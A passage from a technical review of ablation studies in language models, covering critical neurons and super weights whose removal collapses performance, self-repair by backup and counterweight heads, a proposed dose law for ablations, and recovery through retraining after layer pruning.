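The severity of the collapse varies greatly between models. In Gemma-7B, removing three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. Guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 256,000, so the damaged model did far worse than even guessing, because it assigned high probability to wrong tokens. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, raising perplexity from 7 to 101 took 45 removals, and Qin and colleagues found that removing 1,000 neurons was not enough to raise it a hundredfold.

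The scores of three of the largest models also fell to exactly zero on all seven benchmarks tested. These zeros exaggerate how much knowledge the models lost. On one of the benchmarks, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, random answers would have scored about 10%. But the scoring accepted only replies in the form "The answer is (X)", and the damaged models produced strings of backslashes or garbled characters, so they would have scored zero even if they had kept some of their knowledge.

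#### How many neurons there are

Qin and colleagues stress that three neurons are a tiny share of the 1.1 billion in a model with 72 billion parameters, but they do not explain this total. By the usual count, Qwen2.5-72B has about 2.4 million neurons, with 29,568 MLP neurons in each of its 80 layers. Even counting every output of every weight matrix in those layers gives only about 7 million. The finding is still remarkable, since three in 2.4 million is about one in a million.

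Most of the critical neurons belong to the down_proj matrices and seem to be entries in the vector that an MLP layer adds to the stream, so they aren't neurons in the usual sense either. Removing one therefore blocks everything the layer would have written to that entry, including any massive activation. This suggests that Qin and colleagues and Yu and colleagues may have found the same weakness by different methods. It would also fit the finding that removing even the ten highest-ranked of the other neurons in the MLP layers raised perplexity to at most about four times its normal value.

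Qin and colleagues deny that their neurons are merely outliers in scale, and point out that the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors but does not show that the values involved were of ordinary size.

In the super-weight test, zeroing the two largest weights did nothing in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. But removing four critical neurons raised perplexity above a million in Llama-3.2-1B and to about 380,000 in Llama-3.2-3B, and removing eleven raised it from 12 to 401 in the Qwen model. These models therefore probably do have bottlenecks that a search by weight size fails to find.

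Others have reported similar collapses. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes "keystone neurons", which are highly active across many kinds of task and form mostly in the first, general phase of training. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) extends the result to models that process images as well as text.

#### Any one of four is enough

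For two of the smaller models, Qin and colleagues removed the four critical neurons in every possible combination. The results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose normal perplexity is 17.9, were as follows:

| Neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

The rises from removing each of the four neurons separately add up to 1.6, but removing all four together produces a rise of more than a million. The neurons behave like substitutes for each other, since the model works tolerably well as long as any one of them remains. Qin and colleagues attribute the collapse to a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends critically on the others, but in such a circuit, removing one neuron would disable the whole set.

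#### Shrinking the neurons and flipping their sign

Qin and colleagues also multiplied the critical neurons' activations by various factors instead of removing the neurons. The perplexities below are for two models with 70 billion parameters each.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
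| 0 (removed) | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 (sign flipped) | 25.8 | 126 |

In the last row, flipping the sign of each value did far less damage than removing it (setting it to zero). If later layers used the value as information about the text, flipping its sign should have done at least as much damage. In these models, the presence of a large number seems to matter more than its sign.

Normalisation would produce this pattern. Suppose the stream is (100, 1, 1, 1). Its root mean square is about 50, almost all of it due to the large entry, and RMSNorm divides by this, reducing each small entry to 0.02. Changing 100 to −100 leaves the small entries at 0.02, and halving it raises them only to 0.04. Setting it to zero raises them to 1.15, nearly sixty times what they were with the 100 in place.

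This explanation is unproven and does not account for the sudden jump between factors of 0.5 and 0.3. Qin and colleagues doubt that normalisation causes the collapse. When they removed normalisation from one layer at a time in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the collapse still occurred, although the other layers were still normalised. They also recorded no change in the layers' RMSNorm values. A change of exactly zero is odd in a model whose output has changed completely, and may only mean that they measured the vectors after normalisation had already fixed their length.

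### Adjusting critical weights instead of removing them

If a few weights matter so much, training only those weights might seem an efficient way to improve a model. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on ARC-Easy, adjusting a chosen set of weights and leaving the others as they were. They compared the results with LoRA, a common method that trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a full weight matrix. LoRA therefore changes every weight in the matrix in a coordinated way, though it trains few numbers. These are the results for OLMo-1B:

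| What they trained | Trained parameters | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7% |
| Super weights | 100 | 25.3% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Super weights and their neighbours in the matrix | 36,864 | 25.6% |
| Random other weights in the down_proj matrices | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA on the down_proj matrices | 1.3 million | 68.8% |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.9% |

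When Subramanian and colleagues trained the super weights, the model's performance fell to chance, whereas training the same number of random weights improved it. OLMo-7B also fell to chance when they trained its super weights. Training loss went down during these runs but performance on new text collapsed, so the model was overfitting. They conclude that an important weight may not be trainable on its own, because its value has to match those of the surrounding weights. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* similarly reports that the exact values of the parameters attached to keystone neurons are critical.

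"Super weights" is a loose label here. The published list contains only two for each OLMo model, so nearly all of the 100 to 8,192 weights in these runs must have been chosen another way, presumably by their size. The comparison with random weights also comes from a single run. All the methods used the same step size, and training changed the super weights by 8% on average and up to 31%, so smaller steps might have avoided the collapse.

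Taken at face value, the result shows that a part can have a simple role and yet be impossible to change without changing other things. That is not strong evidence that the network is inseparable. The mains voltage in a house has to match every appliance, and raising it by 31% would damage many of them, but an electrician can still describe each appliance separately. The weight changes that LoRA learned had no such weak points. When Subramanian and colleagues repeated the training with the 1,000 largest changes blocked, OLMo-1B scored 62.8%, compared with 62.7% without the block.

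### A fragile whole or a few bottlenecks

These collapses could mean that a network works only as a whole, since losing three numbers out of millions destroyed every ability that Qin and colleagues tested. They could also mean that the network tolerates other removals but has a few bottlenecks that everything passes through. Some removals would be catastrophic under either explanation, so finding another catastrophic neuron would not help to decide between them.

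The distribution of damage over all the parts would help distinguish a fragile whole from a network with bottlenecks. For example, two networks with 1,000 parts each could both have an average perplexity increase of 1 per part removed. In the first, removing any part raises perplexity by 1. In the second, removing one particular part raises it by 1,000, and removing any other part does nothing. The median increase is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second, and the most important part accounts for 0.1% of the total damage in the first and all of it in the second. A fragile whole should look like the first network, or worse, while a network with bottlenecks should look more like the second.

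The published measurements suggest that a few parts matter much more than the rest. Deleting a single layer usually does little damage, as does removing a hundred random neurons. When Qin and colleagues removed 1,000 random MLP neurons from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, perplexity rose from 18 to an average of 113 across random draws, with a standard deviation of 191. If all neurons contributed about equally, different draws would have done similar damage. In a rough model where each draw either did no harm or raised perplexity by a fixed amount, these figures imply that about one draw in five was harmful and raised perplexity by about 480. Most of the damage probably came from the few draws that included an important neuron.

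Qin and colleagues found the same number of critical neurons with 16 texts in five languages, and report that they were the same neurons each time. If everything in the network depended on everything else, we might expect different neurons to be critical for different texts. Neurons they identified in one version of a model were also critical in differently trained versions of it.

A third measurement is how much knowledge the model retains after the damage. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity to 42,024, close to the roughly 50,000 it would get by giving every token equal probability. But when Subramanian and colleagues had it choose the most probable of four answers to science questions, it was right 60.5% of the time. A model that had lost its knowledge of science would have scored about 25%. Much of that knowledge evidently remained and affected the relative probabilities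 of the answers, even though the model could no longer predict ordinary text. This was not true of every model, since Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B fell to chance.

The most direct test is to replace the missing value with a constant. A constant carries no information about the text, so if it restores the model, the rest of the network must have been in working order. Mingjie Sun et al. tried this with massive activations. Setting a handful of them to zero ruined the models they tested, but fixing them at their average values changed almost nothing, so the collapse in those cases was mostly caused by the inserted zeros. Qin et al. and Subramanian et al. used only zeros to remove their critical parts. Repeating their experiments with averages would show how much of the damage came from the zeros.

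On this evidence, the bottleneck reading is considerably more plausible, at least for the models that researchers have examined closely. But nobody has published the full distribution of damage across every neuron or weight in a large model, and searches for critical parts look only for the worst cases. Removing parts one at a time can also miss important ones, such as the four interchangeable neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

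## Checking whether the rest of the network compensates

A small drop in performance after an ablation can mean that the removed part contributes little. It can also mean that the part contributes a lot and that later parts make up for its loss. To find out which, researchers compare the part's direct effect with the drop that actually occurs:

self-repair = direct effect − actual drop in the output

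Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the logit difference between the right and the wrong name, and a later head subtracts 2, so the difference is 1. When we remove the first head, the later head subtracts nothing, and the difference falls from 1 to 0. The first head's direct effect was 3 but the drop is only 1, so the self-repair is 2, and the network seems to have repaired two thirds of the damage.

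"Repair" is an odd word for this, since the model no longer prefers the right name. A different pair of heads would give the same figure if the later head added nothing in the intact model but added 2 once the first head were removed.

| | Later head opposes the first | Later head is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| First head removed | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Actual drop | 1 | 1 |
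| Self-repair | 2 | 2 |

A counterweight is a later component that opposes an earlier one in the intact model. The formula can't distinguish it from a backup, which takes over an earlier component's work after that component is removed. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy models, called erasure and self-repair. To tell which one a real network resembles, we have to compare what the later components contribute before and after the removal.

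### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while working out how GPT-2 small completes the Mary and John sentences. They call the task indirect object identification, because the right answer is the person who receives the drink. A simple way to solve it is to list the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They traced the model's behaviour on this task to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others carry this information to the last position, where it steers the name-copying heads away from "John" and so towards "Mary".

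Wang and colleagues removed the three main name-copying heads by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads do the last step of the task. They then looked for the heads that now had the largest direct effects on the answer, and called the top eight backup heads. These heads were already active in the intact model. Four behaved much like the name-copying heads, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name. Two further heads, the "negative" heads, lowered the right name's logit in the intact model.

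Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so the network learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

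They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the token that the intact model thought most likely. For most layers, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer might also break later ones.

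When McGrath and colleagues removed all the heads in one attention layer, the heads in a later layer sometimes contributed more to the answer. They call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. In one example, removing the heads of layer 18 raised the contribution of layer 20 and left those of the other attention layers almost unchanged. Some late MLP layers also compensated. They lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, but lowered it less after the ablation.

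In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The combined response was also quite predictable. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response, and nearly all of the response came from the opposing MLP layers. Much of what looked like repair therefore belongs in the first column of the table above.

### A head that lowers the right answer

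GPT-2 small has two negative heads, which work against the right answer. This seems strange in a trained model. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, both counted from zero).

One example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Earlier components predict "love", which is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more probable. In the Mary and John sentences, earlier components predict "Mary", and the head lowers that logit in the same way, even though "Mary" is the correct answer.

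McDougall and colleagues tested this description on ordinary web text by removing everything the head does except suppress the words it attends to. They also limited the suppression to the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly. This stripped-down head preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's predictions. The suppression also seems useful, because it makes the model less overconfident.

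Removing the name-copying heads weakens the prediction of "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses it less. The head's weights stay the same, and this compensation requires no mechanism for detecting the damage. The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured in later heads.

The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name the more strongly a name-copying head promotes it. Removing the name-copying heads lifts this inhibition, so the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. The name's logit does not seem to be the trigger, because most backup heads responded much as before when McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the signal that directly raises the logit of "Mary". Something else in the output of the name-copying heads must control the backup heads, but the experiments did not identify it.

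Negative heads can compensate for each other. If we remove head 10.7, the word it would have suppressed remains a strong prediction, so the other negative head, 11.10, suppresses it more.

### Repair on ordinary text

Sentences about two names or a well-known fact might be special cases, so Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on general text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They replaced one head's output at a time with that head's output on unrelated text. They used a million tokens for most of the smaller models. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

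Rushing and Nanda found that many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Some heads' large direct effects did not predict the drop in the logit at all. On some tokens, the model's prediction improved when they removed a head that had been helping. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

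One cause they found involves no later head or neuron. Removing a component usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever is left. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and nothing else responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the divisor therefore makes the drop 38% smaller than the head's contribution.

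Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because the percentages for individual tokens were often extreme, and they had to cap them at 0 and 100%. How often S/S′ exceeded 1 also depended on what replaced the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, it did so on 91% of the selected tokens with resampled values, 99% with the mean, and 100% with zeros.

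Rushing and Nanda also found individual MLP neurons that compensate for a removed head. When they removed one late head in Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that responded most varied between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change a little after an ablation, and that most of these changes cancel out.

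If networks have separable parts, a few identifiable parts should account for any recovery, whereas small changes in many places would favour holism. These results fall between the two. A few neurons often do much of the compensating on a particular token, but a full description would also have to specify which neurons oppose which heads on which text.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that backups may exist because each layer refines a provisional answer held in the stream. If several heads can copy a name, the first to do so would leave the others with little to add. In support of this, they report that the backup heads copy names on some ordinary text, and also when they receive the stream that the name-copying heads normally read. However, heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence do not seem to have backups, so the idea may explain only some of the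 network.

### Putting every ablation on one scale

Removing a component shows a later component's contribution before and after the removal, but not how it changes in between. Suppose a later head's contribution goes from −2 to 0 when we remove an earlier head. If the later head responds in proportion to what it receives, halving the earlier head's output would bring the later head's contribution to −1. But that contribution might instead stay at −2 until the earlier head's output is almost gone.

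Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu propose a way to distinguish the two in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026). They argue that later parts were already opposing the removed part before it was removed, and they reject the conclusion that self-repair has no single explanation. To test their account, they vary the strength of the removed part's signal in steps.

They start with a matched pair of prompts. Let m be the midpoint between the part's values on the two prompts, and let Δ be its value on the partner prompt minus its value on the original. If we set the part to some value v, the dose is

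λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the part as it is, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value.

The neuron that had a value of 5 on one kind of prompt and 3 on the other shows where the replacement methods fall on this scale. On the first kind of prompt, m is 4 and Δ is 3 − 5 = −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × 4/(−2) = −4.

| Replacement | Dose when the neuron reads 5 | Dose when it reads 3 |
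|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Mean (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Swap with the partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −4 | 4 |

Only setting the value to its mean removes the difference here. On the first kind of prompt, setting it to zero takes it far past the partner's value. On the second kind, where a low value is the signal, setting it to zero makes that signal four times as strong.

The dose also depends on the pair of prompts. If the neuron's activation were 5 on one prompt and 4.8 on the other, setting it to zero would be a dose of −49. Researchers who zero the same neuron on different prompts may be giving very different doses without knowing it. This could explain part of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed, though they used resampled values rather than zeros, and the dose of a resampled value varies with the text it comes from.

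### Measuring later parts at each dose

Ahmad and colleagues had four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge whether statements were true or false. They took true statements about well-known facts and made a false version of each by changing one detail. They measured output by the margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's spellings ("true", "True" and so on) minus the average logit of the wrong answer's spellings.

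In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the margin. Swapping these "core" neurons to their values on the partner prompt removed between 53% and 57% of it. The team then measured later parts with a nested intervention, one change inside another:

1. Set the core neurons to a chosen dose on the original prompt, and to the same dose on its partner.
2. Keep them there, and replace a later part's value on the original prompt with the value it now takes on the partner prompt.
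3. Record how much of the margin this second change removes.

The amount removed, E, is the later part's contribution at that dose. The part supports the right answer if E is positive and opposes it if E is negative. The core neurons have the same dose with and without the second change, so the damage they cause cancels out. Unlike a direct effect, E also includes effects that pass through even later components.

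If a later part responds in proportion to the core's signal, its contribution follows a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no difference between the prompts, and γ is the strength and sign of the part's response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the part a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if γ is positive, meaning that it passes the core's signal on.

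The fitted lines for two neurons in the Mistral model show two ways of being a counterweight:

| Dose | Neuron 8773 in layer 31 (γ = −0.398) | Neuron 4907 in layer 24 (γ = −0.093) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.791 | 0.002 |
| 0 | −0.393 | 0.095 |
| −1 (swapped) | 0.005 | 0.188 |

The first neuron opposes the right answer in the intact model, and this opposition disappears as the core's signal reverses. The second contributes almost nothing in the intact model. At the neutral dose it is already halfway to its contribution after a swap, so someone who tested it only before and after the swap would wrongly conclude that it had switched on. A negative γ means that a part works against the core, not necessarily against the right answer, so parts that look like backups can also have a negative γ.

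The team tested 81 directions that the core could influence, mostly single neurons. The slope γ was reliably different from zero in 68 of them (52 counterweights and 16 relays). The team fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked them at ½ and −½. Depending on the model, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation in these new measurements (out-of-sample R²). The typical error was at most 9% of a direction's range.

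In GPT-2 small, the intervention could reach ten heads in the Mary and John task. Seven of them fit the law, and all seven were counterweights. They come from Wang and colleagues' circuit, which has only two negative heads, meaning heads that lower the score of the right answer. At least five of the seven are therefore not negative heads, so the law seems to apply to other kinds of heads too.

Some of these links are also visible in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which a core neuron writes to the stream with the directions that each later part reads. Parts with a closer match tended to respond more strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This comparison can help identify parts that are likely to respond, but it can't predict whether a part is a counterweight or a relay. The models showed the same compensation before instruction tuning,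 mostly on a smaller scale, so instruction tuning did not create it.

### How far the law extends

All the main results concern one task and one answer token. Rather than sampling the 81 directions at random, the team chose them because their output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the network as a whole.

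The law also holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Beyond −1, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines. For the first Mistral neuron, the line predicts a contribution of about 2.4 at a dose of −7, but the measured value was about 1.6. Setting a component to zero can easily give a dose outside this range, as it did for the neuron with readings of 5 and 3. In such cases the law can predict which way a later part will move but not how far.

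The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the law has three adjustable numbers to match only six averages for each direction (three doses on two kinds of statement). It has three because true and false statements need separate "own" values. With a single "own" value, the predictions for Mistral at the new doses were worse than guessing the average. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the extra doses show a smooth response but do not rule out other smooth curves. They add that allowing the line to bend hardly changes its slope, but this is weak support because a bend has little effect on the slope when the doses lie symmetrically around zero.

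This test could miss a true backup. Suppose a part contributes 2 when the core carries no signal (a dose of 0), but nothing when the core carries the original signal (a dose of 1) or the opposite one (a dose of −1). The best straight line through these three points is flat, so the part would be among the 13 directions without a reliable slope. Seven of these had slopes close to zero and may be inactive, but we can't tell that from slopes alone.

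Normalisation is another gap in the explanation. Ahmad and colleagues examined one prominent counterweight in each of three of the models and found that the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of its change. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30%, because deleting a component tends to shorten the stream, while swapping in a value from another prompt need not. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not apply to deletion. Ordinary ablations therefore produce some repair that γ does not describe, so the claim of a single explanation is too strong.

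Self-repair is well established, with studies by partly overlapping teams finding it in GPT-2, Chinchilla, Pythia and Llama models. But the evidence for the straight-line law comes from only one team's measurements, and that team had promised to release its code but had not done so when the paper appeared. Ahmad and colleagues cite two results from other groups that fit their account but do not directly test the law. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions in the Mary and John task that grow linearly with the distance between the original and patched values. Oskin reports that, in 18 models, the contributions that oppose the predicted token are typically seven times as large as those that support it.

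### Switching on or opposing all along

Every response to an ablation comes from weights that the ablation left unchanged, so in one sense the response involves no new mechanism. It is more useful to ask whether someone who had studied only the intact model could have predicted the response.

Under Woodward's test of modularity, a description of one part should still hold after another part is changed. Head 10.7 largely passes if it is described as suppressing words that earlier components predict, which it still does after the name-copying heads are removed. The narrower description "lowers the logit of Mary" would have failed. A failure may therefore show only that the description was too narrow. In that case, self-repair is a reason to improve the description, not evidence that the network has no separable parts.

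The backup heads are a harder case because nobody has fully worked out what they respond to. They respond to the name-copying heads even in the intact model, and the results from GPT-2 small suggest that some of this response is proportional. It would support the holists if many parts stayed inactive until the damage passed some threshold, because studying the intact network would not reveal those parts and every new removal could have unexpected effects.

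Standing opposition doesn't make the parts independent either. In the opening example, the later head cancels two thirds of what the first one adds. That link is too strong for the pair to be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, even though we can predict the effect of removing one head if we know how both behave. The effects of changing different parts also don't always add up. In the models with two core neurons, weakening both at a low dose moved the later parts by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues say this is because when only one core neuron is held at a dose, the other still carries part of the signal.

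The evidence so far suggests that the network compensates in predictable ways on narrow tasks, where researchers know which parts to examine. Nobody has shown this for ordinary text, where the network can compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and not at all for the loss of the same head on the next.

### Correcting an estimate of importance

An ablation result needs correcting if we want to know how much a component contributes in the intact model, but not if we only want to know what happens when we remove it. In the opening example, removing the first head causes a drop of 1. The rest of the network compensates for another 2, so the head contributes 1 + 2 = 3 in the intact model. It is better to report both numbers, because a single figure for "importance" hides the difference.

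The following checks show where any compensation comes from:

1. Measure the part's direct effect in the intact model, and the drop after removing it.
2. Repeat the removal with the final normalisation factor fixed at its intact value. The change in the result is the share due to normalisation.
3. Compare each later component's contribution before and after. A rise from −2 to 0 indicates released opposition, and a rise from 0 to 2 indicates a backup.
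4. Repeat the measurement at several doses between 1 and −1, and check whether the effect is proportional to the change in dose.

The last check can reconcile results that seem to disagree. When the neuron in the table of doses had an activation of 5, replacing that value with the mean lowered a word's logit by 2, with the swapped-in value by 4, and with zero by 10. These replacements changed the activation by 1, 2 and 5 units, so all three experiments measured the same effect, a drop of 2 in the logit per unit.

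In the earlier example where a later neuron reacted only to unnaturally low values, zero ablation lowered the logit by 3.2 per unit, while mean ablation and the swap still lowered it by 2. A mismatch like this means zero ablation has pushed the network into a state where the usual relationship no longer holds.

A rough estimate is enough for many purposes. Rushing and Nanda point out that someone looking for a circuit only needs to know which components matter. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and since repair is generally incomplete, they still stand out after an ablation. Errors are more likely for borderline components and in narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete. In the Mary and John task, someone who looked only at the 5% drop would have concluded that the three main name-copying heads were unimportant.

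## Retraining after removal

A network that performs badly after an ablation may be able to relearn what it lost. Engineers who shrink models depend on this when they remove layers or weights (pruning) and then train the remaining network further (often called healing). To test whether a network is broken beyond repair, we have to ask whether healing restores the lost ability, how much training that takes, and whether the healed network works in the same way as the original.

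With unlimited training, hardly any damage would be permanent, because what remains of the network, if large enough, could relearn everything from scratch. Whether a network is "beyond repair" therefore depends on how much retraining is allowed.

### The recovery fraction and its controls

The natural measure is the share of the lost performance that returns:

recovery fraction = (healed − damaged) / (intact − damaged)

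Suppose a model scores 70 on a test, falls to 40 when we remove a part, and reaches 64 after retraining. It has regained 24 of the 30 lost points, so the recovery fraction is 0.8. Many papers instead report retention, which is the score after retraining divided by the original score, here 91%. A model that fell only to 64 and regained nothing would have the same retention.

The fraction is easy to misread without some controls:

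- Give the intact model the same extra training. If that raises it from 70 to 76, the healed model has regained 24 of 36 points, and the fraction is 0.67.
- Train a fresh replacement part. Put a part with random weights in the gap and train only that part. If it soon works, the rest of the network still supplies what the part needs and can still use its output.
- Train a whole network of the reduced size from random weights, on the same data. Its score shows how much of the recovery could be new learning.
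- Hold the removed weights at zero during healing, or the removed part may simply grow back.

### Healing after cutting layers

Removing a block of layers gives the next layer an input unlike those it received in training. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this mismatch with a small amount of training. They removed the block with the smallest angle between its input and output, then trained the remaining layers on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory.

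The Llama 2 models could lose roughly half of their layers before their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Healing (retraining after removal) moved these thresholds only a little. Without healing, the models' ability to predict ordinary text collapsed at about the same point as MMLU accuracy, but with healing it worsened slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, even where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

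A healed model can therefore predict text almost as well as the intact one and still score no better than chance on exam questions. Its recovery fraction would be near 1 for text prediction and near 0 for the exam.

Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, so even 328 million tokens of retraining is about one six-thousandth of the original amount. That seems far too little to teach a model English again. Most of the ability to predict text that seemed lost was probably still in the remaining layers, and retraining made it usable.

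*Shortened LLaMA* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared light and heavy retraining on Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama. The light version, LoRA on 50,000 instructions with answers, takes less than a day on one processor. The heavy version retrained every weight on a large text corpus, which took about two weeks on eight processors. Accuracy below is the average over seven multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 36%.

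| Parameters removed | Perplexity, light healing | Perplexity, heavy healing | Accuracy, light healing | Accuracy, heavy healing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8 | 14.3 | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| 45% | 37.0 | 16.0 | 47.0% | 57.1% |
| 60% | 68.9 | 17.1 | 40.1% | 55.0% |
| 80% | 1,002 | 20.5 | 37.1% | 49.2% |

The intact model has a perplexity of 17.1 and an accuracy of 65.9%. After losing 20% of its parameters and healing, it predicts text better than before, which gives a recovery fraction above 1. Losing layers is unlikely to have caused the improvement. Vicuna's developers had tuned it on conversations, so two weeks of training on ordinary text would probably have lowered the intact model's perplexity too, which is why the first control matters. In the 60% row, perplexity is back to 17.1 but accuracy is still 11 points below the intact model's, the same pattern that Gromov and colleagues found.

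Healing also hides which layers the intact model needed. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares two ways of choosing layers to cut from Llama-3-8B. After healing, the two methods gave similar results with 25% of the model removed, but not with 50%. Gromov and colleagues did nearly as well by cutting the deepest layers, except the last, and then healing. Damage measured before healing is therefore a better guide to what a layer did.

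### Which abilities come back

Retraining restores a model's performance on multiple-choice tests more easily than on tasks where it has to write out an answer. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) cut 25% of the layers from several models. They had each intact model answer a large set of prompts, then trained its pruned copy on those answers. This worked much better than training on answers from a public dataset. After retraining, Llama-3.1-8B retained about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on mathematics, code and summaries.

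The training data may have been too general for mathematics. To check, Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights on problems from GSM8K and tested the models on other problems from the same set. Llama's accuracy had fallen from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining raised it to 51.5%, a recovery fraction of 0.65. Qwen's had fallen from 89.4% to 2.1% and rose to 65.2%, a fraction of 0.72. Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% originally, so its recovery fraction is at most 0.25.

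At least some of what the models failed to regain after retraining was arithmetic itself, not just the ability to stay on track through a long solution. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with questions like "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", where the whole answer is one digit. Pruning lowered accuracy to an average of 29% across three models, and retraining restored only part of it. In a longer problem, one pruned model calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

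More training may not be enough either. Nvidia had removed half the layers from Llama-3.1-8B, trained the smaller model on about 94 billion tokens to reproduce the intact model's outputs (distillation), and released it. Shrestha and colleagues trained this model further, after which it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the intact model's score. It also still did poorly on the one-digit questions, on which the cut had lowered accuracy from 58% to 13%. Shrestha and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because Nvidia's model differs from their own in the share of layers cut, the method of choosing them, the training data and the later training. They add that Nvidia reported better results after further training that included mathematics and code, and they do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

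The network may have lost arithmetic because it is now too shallow, rather than because removing layers damaged it. With half as many layers, it has half as many steps in which to calculate, which may be too few however long it trains. Training a new network of the same depth on the same data would distinguish between these explanations.

### Healed networks against fresh ones

Companies already build small models by cutting down large ones. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the company Mistral repeatedly pruned a larger model and, after each cut, trained the result to match the original's outputs. It reports that this takes much less computation than training each small model from scratch. Such comparisons can leave out the computation used to train the large model.

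In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) accounted for the data used to train the original network. They trained a network with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of it by various methods, and retrained what was left on another 50 billion. They also trained networks of the same reduced shape from random weights, in separate runs on the 50 billion retraining tokens alone and on all 250 billion. The figures are average accuracies over eight multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 34%.

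| What they removed (method) | Fresh network, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and healed | Fresh network, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the layers (Minitron) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
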